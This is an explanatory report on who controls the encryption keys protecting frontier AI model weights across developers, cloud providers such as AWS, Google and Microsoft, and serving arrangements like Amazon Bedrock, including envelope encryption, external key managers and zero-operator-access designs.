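# Who holds the keys to frontier AI model weights: developers, cloud providers and serving partners

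## How weights are encrypted and what it means to hold the key

A trained AI model is stored as a very large collection of numbers called weights. Anyone with a readable copy of them and enough suitable chips can run the model without help from the company that trained it. That makes a copy valuable and, for the most capable ("frontier") models, possibly dangerous, so companies encrypt the files that hold the weights. Encryption makes a file unreadable without a short secret called the key. Key custody means control over storing the key, authorising its use and withdrawing it. For frontier models, custody often involves several companies, because AI developers rarely own all the machines that run their models.

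### The parties, and why weights travel

The developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains the model. The cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google or Microsoft, owns and operates the machines. A serving partner is a company other than the developer that runs the model for users, and it may be the cloud provider. The end customer is the person or organisation that sends prompts. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, distinguishes between a cloud provider selling machines on which the developer builds its own service and selling inference, which is the work of running the model on an input.

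Developers put weights on other companies' machines mostly because they don't have enough machines of their own. Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the company's filing to go public. Its suppliers include Google, Amazon and SpaceX. SpaceX's prospectus lists a contract at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to the newsletter analysis *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A rented chip needs access to a copy of Claude's weights to serve Claude, so renting chips means sending copies into buildings that someone else controls.

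Some end customers also want the cloud provider to run the model. AWS recommends Amazon Bedrock, its service for running AI models, to organisations that need AWS to be the only company processing their data, or that need the service to fall under AWS's security certifications. AWS operates the software that runs Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic itself operates Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS handles login and billing (Anthropic, *Claude Platform on AWS*). AWS is therefore a serving partner on Bedrock but closer to a sales channel for Claude Platform. Both can offer the same model, as they did with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 (AWS, 2026). Google Cloud had begun general sales of the previous version, Fable 5, in June (Gerstenhaber, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

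### Data keys and wrapping keys

A checkpoint is the file or set of files that stores a model's weights. At two bytes per weight, the checkpoint of a hypothetical model with 500 billion weights fills one terabyte. That is an ordinary size, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of mid-2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters.

The developer encrypts this terabyte with a 256-bit data key, which is only 32 bytes long. There are 2^256 possible keys, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, so nobody will find the right one by trying them all. A thief who takes the encrypted file can't read the weights without the key.

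But the 32 bytes have to live somewhere too. The usual solution is to encrypt them with another key, the wrapping key, which stays inside a key management service (KMS), a service that stores wrapping keys and uses them on request. Engineers call the scheme envelope encryption. AWS reduces it to two operations, which for the example are:

encrypted checkpoint = Encrypt(data key, checkpoint)

wrapped data key = Encrypt(wrapping key, data key)

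The wrapped data key is useless to anyone who cannot use the wrapping key, so the developer can store it beside the checkpoint. Loading the model reverses the process, following the order in Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*. A server fetches the encrypted checkpoint and the wrapped data key, then sends the wrapped key to the KMS. The KMS uses the wrapping key to recover the 32-byte data key and returns it. The server then decrypts the terabyte checkpoint itself.

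The wrapping key never leaves the KMS. The checkpoint is never sent there, and sending it would be impractical. Google's KMS accepts at most 64 KiB per request, so the example checkpoint would take about 15 million requests. AWS keeps wrapping keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that carry out the encryption internally. According to AWS's *Generate data keys*, the KMS can also create the data key, returning one readable copy and one wrapped copy and storing neither.

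Envelope encryption suits a model that runs in several places. To give another party access, the developer can encrypt the same 32-byte data key under another wrapping key, without re-encrypting the terabyte of weights. A checkpoint split into many pieces can have a data key for each piece and a single wrapping key that encrypts all the data keys.

### A running model needs readable weights

Encryption protects model weights in storage and as they cross a network, and RAND, an American research organisation, recommends both uses. It does not protect them while the model is answering a prompt, because inference consists largely of multiplying inputs by weights, and the chip needs the unencrypted weights to do this. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, would remove this need, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it not yet usable at the scale and speed that inference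 requires. A running server therefore has readable weights in its memory. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out that on an ordinary machine, anyone with privileged access can read that memory.

A key protects stored copies and controls who can start a server, but it gives its holder little control over a server that is already running. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk. When a virtual server connects to the disk, AWS uses the customer's wrapping key to unwrap the data key, which then stays in the machine's hardware. If the customer later disables the wrapping key, the server can still read from and write to the disk. But if someone disconnects the disk, an attempt to attach it again will fail.

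A model server is, if anything, harder to cut off this way, because it needs the data key only once, when it loads the weights, and then keeps the whole terabyte of weights in memory. Anyone who has already copied the readable weights no longer needs a key.

### Degrees of control over the wrapping key

Cloud companies sell several degrees of control over the wrapping key. They use "customer" to mean whoever rents the cloud account, which for weights is normally the developer or a serving partner, not the end customer. Vendors use the names of these options inconsistently, as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, complains in *Key Responsibility Models* (2025). The association's companion article, *Choosing the Right Key Responsibility Model* (2026), gives definitions that can be ordered by increasing customer control.

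Provider-managed keys give the customer the least control. The cloud provider creates, stores and uses them, and the customer does little more than leave encryption switched on. Under Google's default, customers cannot view the keys or check the logs of their use, and data from several customers may share one wrapping key, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service overview*. AWS has two versions. Customers cannot see, audit or delete an "AWS owned" key. They can read the permissions and logs of an "AWS managed" key, an older type, but cannot change anything about it.

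A customer-managed key is also stored in the provider's KMS, but the customer decides which accounts and programs may use it, can disable or delete it, and gets a log of its use.

With bring your own key (BYOK), the customer creates the key on other equipment and imports it into the provider's KMS. This gives the customer less control than the name suggests, because the provider's systems still use the imported key every time they unwrap a data key. At AWS, the customer encrypts the key before sending it, and a hardware module decrypts it on arrival. The customer keeps the original while, in AWS's words, "allowing AWS KMS to use a copy of it".

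The Cloud Security Alliance concludes that under BYOK the provider can still decrypt the data. AWS's *Protecting imported key material* states that the key never leaves the module in readable form and that the customer's access policies alone determine its use. Both statements can be true, because AWS is describing how it built the system and the Alliance is describing who operates it. A customer who imports a key depends on the provider's engineering and good conduct just as much as a customer whose key the KMS generated.

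BYOK has some smaller benefits. The customer knows how the key was generated, has a backup copy outside the cloud, can set an expiry date, and can delete the key material from AWS without the usual wait of 7 to 30 days. BYOK helps only slightly with cutting off access, since a customer can disable any customer-managed key immediately.

With hold your own key (HYOK), the wrapping key stays in an external key manager, a system that the cloud provider does not run and that handles the provider's requests to use the key. Google Cloud promises that such keys are "never sent to Google". The customer takes on more upkeep and a risk of outages, because a cloud service that needs the key stops working when it cannot reach the key manager.

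The Cloud Security Alliance says HYOK gives "high assurance" that the provider cannot decrypt certain data. That is fair for stored copies, as long as the key manager rejects the provider's requests. It cannot be true of weights in use on an ordinary server that the provider operates, because every approved request gives the provider's systems a readable data key, wherever the wrapping key is stored.

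### Trusted execution environments

None of these options hides the weights in a running server's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to keep its memory unreadable to the machine's operator and operating system. It can also produce an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what software it is running. The developer can then require the KMS to unwrap the data key only for a TEE whose attestation matches an agreed policy. This is called attested key release, and it is the basis of an Anthropic design for running Claude on other companies' machines.

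For large models, the protection must also cover the AI chips, which are separate from the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name NVIDIA's H100 as a chip with built-in support. Cohere's *Security Model*, which documents a commercial service of this kind, lists some remaining risks: attacks that infer secrets from timing or other leaks, attacks by people with deep physical access to the hardware, and the operator's ability to stop the machine.

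### Four questions about any arrangement

"Who holds the key?" turns out to be too coarse a question. It breaks into four:

1. Who stores the wrapping key?
2. Who decides when a server may use it?
3. Who can see the weights once a server has decrypted them?
4. Who can withdraw access?

Suppose the developer of the one-terabyte model rents ordinary servers and protects the checkpoint with a customer-managed key. The cloud provider stores the key, and the developer decides which servers may use it. The developer's engineers can see the decrypted weights, and so can any of the provider's staff who have operator access, meaning the ability to reach a customer's data or a running workload. How many have it depends on the provider. AWS designed its Nitro servers to allow no operator access, and a third party has reviewed that design, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note. The developer can withdraw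 access by disabling the key, though a server that is already running keeps running until it next has to unwrap the data key.

If the cloud provider instead acts as serving partner and runs the model in its own account, under a key whose permissions it sets, the encryption may be identical to that in the previous case. But the answer to all four questions is now the provider, at least on the technical side, and the developer has whatever rights the contract gives it.

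### Keys for weights and keys for prompts

The four questions are about the key that encrypts the weights. Much of what AI companies advertise as customer-controlled encryption covers the end customer's prompts, files and replies, not the weights.

OpenAI sells business customers Enterprise Key Management, which encrypts their content. OpenAI generates the data keys, and the customer's own key management service (KMS) wraps them with a key that stays outside OpenAI's systems. The terms for such arrangements are used loosely. OpenAI calls this one "bring your own key" (BYOK), but by the Cloud Security Alliance's definitions it is closer to "hold your own key" (HYOK). Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes a similar product that encrypts "data that Claude stores". The protected items Anthropic listed in June 2026 were message content, attachments, tool settings and backups,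 and did not include Claude's weights.

OpenAI keeps unwrapped data keys in memory but checks them against the customer's KMS every hour, so a revoked key typically stops working within an hour, according to OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*. Anthropic gives about the same figure. A bank that revokes its key makes its own stored conversations unreadable, permanently if it has destroyed the key. The model keeps running for everyone else, and revoking the key gives the bank no additional control over the weights.

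TEEs can cause the same confusion, because a system may use them to protect prompts, weights or both. In the service Cohere describes, the TEE generates the keys that protect prompts and never shares them with Cohere, so neither Cohere, which offers the model, nor the cloud provider can read what the end customer sends. A developer protecting weights wants to keep them from the host, and sometimes from the end customer as well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting prompts and protecting weights as independent aims that need separate designs.

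Sales material seldom makes clear whether a protection covers customer data or model weights. Claude Fable 5.1 belongs to a class of models with extra data-retention and safety-review rules. AWS has announced a programme that will let eligible customers use such models while "keeping their data in a cloud environment they control". That promise covers the customers' own data and gives them no control over the weights.

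## Keeping the key outside the cloud: external key managers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer a form of hold your own key (HYOK), and the three versions work in much the same way. Amazon launched External Key Store in 2022, Google sells Cloud External Key Manager, and Microsoft opened a limited preview of its closest equivalent in July 2026.

### How AWS External Key Store handles a data key

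The customer supplies two components, according to AWS's *External key stores*. One is the external key manager, which holds the wrapping key and can be a hardware security module or ordinary software anywhere outside AWS. The other is a proxy, a program that passes messages between AWS and the key manager and translates them into the format the manager accepts. AWS never contacts the key manager directly.

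Suppose the developer of the one-terabyte model keeps its checkpoint in an AWS storage service and protects it with an external key. Encryption then takes six steps:

1. The storage service asks the KMS for a data key.
2. The KMS generates a 256-bit data key and encrypts it with a key that AWS holds.
3. The KMS signs a request and sends it to the proxy, with the encrypted data key and the name of the external key to use. The readable data key stays inside AWS.
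4. The proxy checks the signature. It can also apply the developer's own rules, for instance about which AWS accounts may use the key. It then passes the request to the key manager.
5. The key manager encrypts the data key a second time, with the external key, and sends the result back through the proxy.
6. The KMS gives the storage service the readable data key and the doubly wrapped copy. The service encrypts the checkpoint, destroys the readable key and stores the wrapped copy beside the checkpoint.

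To read the checkpoint, the service sends the wrapped copy of the data key back to the KMS, which forwards it through the proxy to the key manager. The key manager removes the outer layer of encryption, the KMS removes the inner layer, and the service receives the unencrypted data key. If the key manager rejects the request or doesn't respond, the service cannot decrypt the checkpoint.

In the notation used earlier:

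wrapped data key = Encrypt(external key, Encrypt(AWS's key, data key))

Because the data key is encrypted in two layers, neither the developer nor AWS can unwrap it alone, and either can block decryption. A thief who breaks into the developer's key manager won't find a readable data key there, because the manager only handles it in encrypted form. The developer can't read its own stored file without AWS, and it can't rebuild AWS's key if someone deletes it, so a sensible developer would keep another copy of the weights somewhere else.

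### When the key manager does not answer

Every unwrapping now depends on the customer's equipment. AWS's *Create an external key store* recommends a key manager that can handle 1,800 requests a second, answers each within 250 milliseconds, and is close enough to the AWS data centres for a network round trip of 35 milliseconds or less. AWS also recommends at least two key managers that share the same keys, in case one fails.

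The KMS retries once after a network timeout, so a request can take about half a second to fail, according to AWS's *Monitor external key stores*. If the proxy's security certificate expires, all data encrypted under the external keys becomes inaccessible until someone renews the certificate. A customer could also lock itself out by running the proxy on an AWS server that itself needs the external key.

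The failure spreads to every AWS service that relies on the key. A customer may be unable to start virtual servers, fetch stored files or connect to its databases. One AWS product manager described the arrangement as "running your own tunnel to oxygen through a very fragile path". AWS recommends it only to customers with a regulatory or compliance need to keep keys outside its data centres. The risk of an outage is real, and AWS charges the same $1 per key per month for this arrangement and its standard product, so it earns no higher key fee by recommending the standard one.

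The number of requests is only a minor obstacle for model weights. If 200 servers each load a checkpoint from one encrypted disk, the key manager has to answer about 200 requests. If the developer has split the checkpoint into 1,000 files, each with its own data key, the 200 servers need 200,000 unwrappings, which take just under two minutes at 1,800 a second. A key manager outage is a bigger worry. Servers already running the model can carry on, but until the outage ends the developer can't replace a failed server or add more when demand rises.

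### Google's version, with a reason for each request

Google also encrypts the data key with a key of its own before sending it to the outside key manager. Google Cloud supports external keys for file storage, virtual server disks and Vertex AI, its AI platform. Google's time limit is tighter than Amazon's. Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* gives it as 150 milliseconds and recommends at least two copies of the key manager, each on at least three machines.

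A customer that doesn't want this work can have a partner company run the key manager. The wrapping key is then outside both Google's systems and the customer's own, and the partner also has a part in key custody.

Google's main addition is Key Access Justifications, which attaches a reason code to each request for the key. The customer sets a policy on which reasons to accept. With an external key and a supported key manager, the manager itself enforces that policy, outside Google's systems. Four of the codes, with the effects of refusal that Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* describes, are:

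| Reason code | Who wants the key, and why | If the customer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS | The customer's own account is using its data | The service becomes unavailable |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION | Google's automated systems are doing work such as backup or indexing | The service becomes unavailable |
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT | Google staff are handling the customer's support request | Staff may be unable to resolve some requests |
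| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE | Google staff are troubleshooting | The service becomes less reliable, and recovery from outages is harder |

Other codes cover reviews for fraud and abuse, and legal demands for data. The effect of refusing a legal demand depends on the law on court orders, including the US CLOUD Act.

AWS also tells the proxy which account is requesting the key, so a customer can refuse particular accounts. Google's codes allow a finer distinction, so a developer could let its own servers load the weights but refuse a Google engineer who wants to open the same stored file while fixing a fault.

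Google's systems write the justification codes, and the key manager cannot independently check them. Some codes are also vague. For example, CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING appears when a technical problem prevents a more precise code, and it can mean either the customer's own activity or access by Google's support staff. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* recommends accepting it to reduce the risk of an outage. A developer that follows this advice may allow some staff access that it meant to refuse.

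The system also applies only when stored data becomes data in use, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*. Once a server has loaded the weights for an approved reason, the justification codes do not control who reads its memory. Customers can use the feature only with Assured Workloads, Google's set of compliance controls, and only two makers of external key managers, Fortanix and Thales, support it.

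### Microsoft's two equivalents

Microsoft's closest equivalent is an extension of Managed HSM, a service that keeps each customer's keys in dedicated hardware in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* describes an option to keep the key on the customer's own hardware instead. When an Azure service needs to unwrap a data key, Managed HSM forwards the request to that hardware and returns the result. The customer can disconnect the hardware at any time.

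The preview covers only stored data, and customers have to ask Microsoft to switch it on. Microsoft's uptime guarantee ends where its service calls the customer's proxy. The customer's side has 250 milliseconds to answer, according to *Azure Managed HSM External Key Management*, a guide from the hardware maker Securosys.

Microsoft says the feature is for "meeting specific regulatory constraints, not increasing baseline security". It argues that its operators already cannot read keys in Managed HSM. Moving the key elsewhere adds little for customers who trust that claim. It would let other customers block decryption of stored files, but they would have just as much reason to worry about Microsoft's access to a server with readable weights in memory.

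An older Microsoft product avoids that problem, though only for documents. Microsoft's *What is Double Key Encryption (DKE)?* explains how Office encrypts a file with two keys, one held by Microsoft and one controlled by the customer. Office programs decrypt the file on the user's own computer, so Microsoft's cloud services, including its AI assistant Copilot, can't read the stored copy, and users can't view it online. This protects the file better than an external key manager protects a model running on ordinary servers, but it is possible only because the cloud doesn't need to process the document.

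### Withdrawing the key from 200 machines

Suppose the developer rents 200 ordinary AWS servers to run its model. Most load the checkpoint from an encrypted disk, and a few fetch it from S3, Amazon's file storage. The external key protects both the disk and S3 copies. The developer then switches off the proxy, which AWS describes as "effectively a kill switch".

| Machines | State at noon | What happens next |
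|---|---|---|
| 180 | Answering prompts, with the weights in memory | They carry on |
| 10 | Reading the checkpoint from an attached disk | They finish loading and start answering prompts |
| 4 | Fetching the checkpoint from S3 as many separate files | They may continue for a few minutes, then fail |
| 6 | Switched off, with encrypted disks | They cannot start |

A few minutes after the developer withdraws the key, 190 machines are running the model, ten more than at noon.

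The ten machines can finish loading because their disks were already attached, as in AWS's encrypted-disk example. The four machines using S3 can keep fetching files until S3 discards the data key, which one common setting keeps for a few minutes to avoid calling the KMS for every file. AWS documents what happens to disks and files, not to weights in a chip's memory, but the 180 machines have already finished decrypting and need no key.

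These results apply to AWS. Another provider could decide to shut down running servers when the key to their disks becomes unavailable.

A machine can no longer run the model once it has to unwrap the data key again. That happens if someone stops and restarts the server, replaces it after a hardware fault, or detaches its disk. Restarting only the model software doesn't force another unwrap, because the software can reread the checkpoint from the still-attached disk. If 2% of the running machines needed a restart or replacement each day, about 104 of the 190 would still be running the model after 30 days.

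To stop the model at noon, the developer has to shut down the servers as well as withdraw the key. This is easy in most emergencies. For example, if an intruder has stolen an employee's password, the developer can withdraw the key and tell AWS to stop all 200 machines. If the dispute is with the cloud provider, the developer can be less sure that the machines will stop, because the provider's systems carry out the shutdown command.

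The developer could instead write its model software to contact the key manager every hour and erase the weights if access is denied. OpenAI's hourly check on customers' keys works similarly. But a provider that wanted to keep the model running could alter the software or copy the weights out of memory before they were erased. The developer can therefore rely on the check only as far as it can be sure that the machine is running the software it supplied.

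### Why withdrawal does not recall a copy

Withdrawing the key changes what the key manager will do in future but doesn't affect information that has already left. Whether it protects a stolen copy therefore depends on what the thief has.

Withdrawing the external key prevents a thief who has only the encrypted checkpoint and the wrapped data key from reading the weights. It does not help if the thief has already copied the readable weights. Nor does it help if the thief has the encrypted checkpoint and the readable 32-byte data key, because the thief can then decrypt the checkpoint at any time without contacting the key manager again.

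Changing the wrapping key wouldn't help in that last case, because the same data key would still open the file. The developer would have to re-encrypt the checkpoint with a new data key and delete the old version. Even then, a thief who had already taken the old file could read it.

HYOK is better at dealing with forgotten copies. If the developer permanently destroys the external key, every encrypted copy that depends on it becomes unreadable, including old backups that nobody can find. The key manager can also keep its own log, independent of the provider's, of each time it helped to unwrap a data key. The developer can't tell from this log what anyone did with the data key afterwards.

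### What customers can control with their own keys today

Amazon Bedrock lets end customers encrypt some model weights with their own keys. A customer can fine-tune a model that Bedrock offers, training it further on the customer's own examples, or import a customised open model such as Llama. By default, AWS encrypts these custom models with "AWS owned" keys. For an imported model, the customer can add a second layer of encryption with a customer-managed key, according to AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models*.

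Bedrock uses the customer's key through a grant, a standing permission that lasts as long as the model is in use. It uses this grant to create short-lived grants for particular jobs, such as importing the model or answering prompts. If the customer revokes the grant or changes the key's permissions, Bedrock can no longer access the model. AWS does not specify how long a copy already in memory would keep working.

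The customer's key also helps control who may use a fine-tuned model. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, Bedrock stores a small piece of encrypted text alongside the model. When a person or program requests the model, Bedrock has the KMS decrypt that text to check that the requester has access to the key.

AWS says that services that accept customer-managed keys for this type of encryption also accept keys in an external key store. A bank should therefore be able to keep the key to its customised Llama model outside AWS, although Bedrock would still have to decrypt the weights to run the model. This does not give the bank a key to Claude or the other developers' models that AWS hosts on Bedrock.

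OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management protects customer content, including fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI, a customer that revokes its key can no longer use its existing models fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. It has to close the affected project and start another with a new key. The customer's key management service can pass requests to an external key manager, and OpenAI can't see this step. A customer can therefore hold a key outside every cloud and use it to block access to its own fine-tuned models, but it has no key to the weights of the model that OpenAI trained.

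The documentation for the three external key managers names no frontier developer that uses HYOK for its weights, and OpenAI's guides to key management cover only customers' content. This is weak evidence that no developer uses HYOK for its weights, because technical manuals seldom name customers and developers have good reason not to publicize how they protect their weights. A developer may also have disclosed its use of HYOK elsewhere.

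The Cloud Security Alliance recommends HYOK to organisations that use several clouds and want one key system for all of them. This description fits Anthropic, which could therefore plausibly benefit from HYOK. But a developer that writes its own loading software may not need any of these products, because its servers can request the data key directly from a system the developer runs, without using the provider's KMS. This would give the developer as much control as HYOK does.

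## Amazon Bedrock: the cloud provider hosts Claude and GPT models in its own accounts

A developer that rents servers and writes its own loading software can keep the wrapping key to itself. With Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic and OpenAI instead deliver their models to AWS, which loads and runs them on its own servers and bills for their output. End customers send prompts and receive replies, but never the weights.

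AWS uses a separate "model deployment account" for each developer, according to its *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Each account is an isolated part of AWS with its own storage, machines and permissions. The developers cannot access these accounts. Anthropic also tells customers in *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* that its staff have no access to the machines that run Claude there.

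This arrangement suits a bank that wants to use Claude without showing Anthropic its documents. It also puts copies of Anthropic's most valuable property, its model weights, in accounts that Anthropic's engineers can't inspect.

### From the developer's checkpoint to an answer

AWS has published only parts of the route that the weights take. One description comes from AWS Community's *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture* (2024), a summary of an AWS conference talk. It predates Bedrock's newer engine, so some details may have changed. For the one-terabyte model used earlier, the route would look roughly like this:

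| Step | What happens | Who could hold a readable copy |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The developer sends the checkpoint to AWS | The developer, which keeps its original |
| Storage | AWS keeps the checkpoint in S3, in an account separate from the one that handles requests | Also any person or program allowed both to fetch the file and to use its key |
| Loading | A server in an account owned by the Bedrock team fetches and decrypts the checkpoint | Also the server itself, and anyone able to read its memory |
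| Answering | The end customer sends an encrypted prompt, and the server returns a reply | No one new, because the end customer receives only the reply |

Some customers pay for machines reserved for them alone, but those machines are in AWS's account too. When a customer fine-tunes a model, AWS copies the developer's model and trains the copy on the customer's examples, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs*. In the 2024 design, the fine-tuned model also stayed in the model deployment account, although the customer could hold a key to it.

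From the storage step onwards, the developer depends on AWS to control who can make a readable copy of the weights. Most of what AWS has published about that control covers the loading and answering steps.

### What Mantle removes, signs and measures

Mantle is the newer of Bedrock's inference engines, the systems that run the models. Its lead engineer, Anthony Liguori, described it in December 2025 in AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. Bedrock's baseline was to give staff only the access their jobs required and to log its use. AWS designed Mantle for "zero operator access", meaning staff have no technical means of reaching customer data.

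AWS built Mantle without the usual tools for logging in to a server to investigate faults, including Secure Shell (SSH), AWS's own Session Manager and serial consoles, which give direct text access to a machine. Staff instead manage the servers through automated systems and a restricted set of commands.

AWS also requires a valid digital signature on every update to the inference software, so an engineer can't quietly install a modified version that copies data to a file.

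Mantle's servers also use attestation. A component called NitroTPM records and signs measurements of the software on a server, which would change if a program were modified. AWS applies these signed measurements to the services that handle model weights and run inference.

All this depends on the Nitro System, the custom hardware and software under AWS's modern servers. On a typical cloud machine, administrators have full control of the hypervisor, the program that divides the machine into virtual servers. Nitro's hypervisor accepts only a limited set of commands, and none of them returns customer data. AWS acknowledges in a white paper that when a rare fault appears, engineers can't examine it on the production machine and have to reproduce it on separate test hardware with the customer's help.

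It is less clear how the design covers AI chips, whose memory holds the weights during inference. Amazon (2026) advertises "zero operator access at the chip" for OpenAI's models on Bedrock but does not explain the mechanism in its announcement.

It is also uncertain whether Mantle runs Anthropic's newest models. Customers can reach Claude Fable 5.1 through Mantle's web address, but they have to use an older Bedrock address for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The address doesn't establish which machines run a model. In July, Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* listed several models, including Fable 5, that ran on the same infrastructure whichever address the customer used. The same may well be true of Fable 5.2, since AWS now says Bedrock as a whole uses zero operator access, with some exceptions.

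### Promises about prompts and promises about weights

AWS promises that no operator "from AWS, the customer, or a model provider" can access prompts and replies as Mantle processes them. It makes no matching promise about model weights, which it mentions only as something the measured services handle.

Mantle should still protect weights to some extent, because they are in the same running servers as the prompts. An AWS engineer who wanted a copy of Claude couldn't log in to a Mantle server or run unsigned software on one, but might still get the weights from the stored checkpoint or through the signed software.

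The checkpoint is stored outside the inference servers. On its page about staff access, AWS lists its key management service and its virtual servers among the systems with zero operator access, but it doesn't list S3. AWS says S3 customers can encrypt their files so that it cannot use the key without their authorisation. This is strong protection for a bank that stores its own records. But AWS owns the accounts in which Bedrock runs models, so if it also owns the key to the weights, it can authorise itself. The protection then depends on AWS's internal permissions, logs and approval rules, including a rule that several people must approve sensitive operations.

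Signing makes it harder for one engineer to take the weights by changing the software, but AWS decides what to sign. It could approve a version that exports the weights, so its executives might be able to take them. Attestation would reveal such a change only to someone who knew the software's expected fingerprint and could check it. AWS does not say in its post that developers can make this check, or that it releases the key to the weights only to servers that pass. It does sell NitroTPM attestation to customers who rent virtual servers, so a developer running its own service on AWS could build such a check.

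Even then, AWS designed both the hardware that produces the measurements and the software they describe, so a developer relying on them would be trusting AWS's account of its own machines. That may be reasonable, particularly if someone outside AWS has examined the machines.

### The outside review of Nitro

NCC Group, a British security consultancy, has reviewed part of the system. AWS engaged it in the last quarter of 2022 to examine the Nitro System's design and some specific security claims, according to Redford (2023), in *Public Report*. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, lists the seven claims:

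- AWS employees have no way to log in to the underlying machine.
- No administrative command can read customer content on it.
- Employees cannot read customer content on its local storage or on encrypted disks.
- Employees cannot read encrypted data crossing the network.
- Every administrative command requires authentication and permission.
- AWS logs every use of these commands.
- The machines run only tested, signed software, and no employee can install code on them directly.

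NCC Group found no gaps that would compromise these claims "as a matter of design". This helps support Mantle, which relies on the same foundation. But NCC Group reviewed the architecture, and a sound design can still have faults in the code. It published its report in May 2023, more than two years before AWS described Mantle, so it didn't assess Mantle's software or how Bedrock stores weights.

Auditors also cover Bedrock in AWS's SOC reports, which are standard assessments of a company's internal controls. The reports give customers some assurance that AWS follows its own procedures, but they are weaker evidence on the narrower technical question of whether an insider could copy a particular model's weights.

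### OpenAI's models arrive on Bedrock

OpenAI's frontier models first became available on AWS on 28 April 2026, in a limited preview. OpenAI (2026) announced three products: its models, including GPT-5.5; its coding agent, Codex; and Bedrock Managed Agents, a service for building agents. Bedrock processes customer data even when customers use OpenAI's own Codex program.

AWS rolled out GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex more widely in June and made the three GPT-5.6 models generally available on 9 July. It added two cybersecurity models for eligible customers in August and GPT-6 Astra in September. Managed Agents was still in preview in December.

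On 25 June, AWS announced that OpenAI's models in GovCloud, its separate regions for US government work, had received security approvals at FedRAMP High, for civilian agencies, and at the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5 (*OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). These approvals do not cover classified networks. Mantle also runs the models in GovCloud.

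OpenAI's developer guide distinguishes zero operator access from zero data retention. Zero operator access means that AWS staff cannot sign in to Mantle's machines or reach the data on them. A customer can have this without zero data retention, which means that AWS does not save prompts and replies to persistent storage.

By default, when AWS's automated filters flag a prompt, AWS keeps it for up to 30 days so that other software can check it for abuse. One of the interfaces also saves every reply for 30 days so that the customer can retrieve it later, unless the customer turns this off. Turning it off doesn't guarantee that AWS saves nothing. A customer that needs that guarantee has to ask AWS for zero retention, which AWS decides on for each account and model. OpenAI receives no content under either the default setting or zero retention.

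Zero operator access also has an exception. If AWS's systems detect apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, AWS may move the image out of the protected environment for review and report it to the authorities.

The guide covers prompts and replies in some detail, but does not mention how AWS stores OpenAI's weights or who can decrypt them.

### Anthropic's conditions on the use of Fable

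A developer that can't enter the account where its model runs also can't see how people use the model. This became a problem with Claude Fable 5, which went on sale on 9 June 2026. Anthropic wanted prompts and replies kept for 30 days, with some human review, because some patterns of misuse aren't visible in a single exchange. To use the model on Bedrock, customers had to agree to share this data with Anthropic. AWS warned in its launch post that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

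Cloud security researcher Chris Farris objected in an article for the security research firm Securosis that customers had chosen Bedrock as a neutral place between them and the developers, and that AWS had given up that neutrality without warning them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes a German user who called the change "a deal breaker".

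AWS has since changed the arrangement and now keeps Fable prompts and replies itself for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them. Nothing goes to Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Bedrock rejects requests for Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 unless the customer's settings allow this review or AWS has approved an exemption. Anthropic can therefore set conditions on the use of its model without running the servers, but it relies on AWS to enforce them.

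The change addresses Farris's main objection, since Anthropic no longer sees the data. It also makes "zero operator access" slightly misleading for Fable customers. AWS staff still can't log in to the inference servers, but some may read prompts that the filters flag.

Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the programme AWS and Anthropic built for such models, are exempt from retention until the end of 2026. After that, AWS plans to let them encrypt the retained material with their own keys, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

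### How Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

A US export control order required Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone three days after the launch.

For Bedrock, AWS wrote in a status notice, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic announced that it would restore Fable 5 to its own services the next day, and to AWS and other clouds "as quickly as possible".

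So a developer can get its model taken off Bedrock worldwide, at least when AWS cooperates. AWS had a strong reason to cooperate here because a US government order prompted the request. It might be less willing in a commercial dispute with the developer.

The notice covers users' access, not what happened to the weights. AWS could have blocked requests to the model but left the checkpoint in storage and even kept the servers running, which would have made the service easier to restore later.

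### Who holds the keys to the weights

AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI don't say in their public guides to Bedrock who holds the wrapping keys for Claude or GPT weights. They also don't say whether a developer can disable those keys or require AWS to delete its copies.

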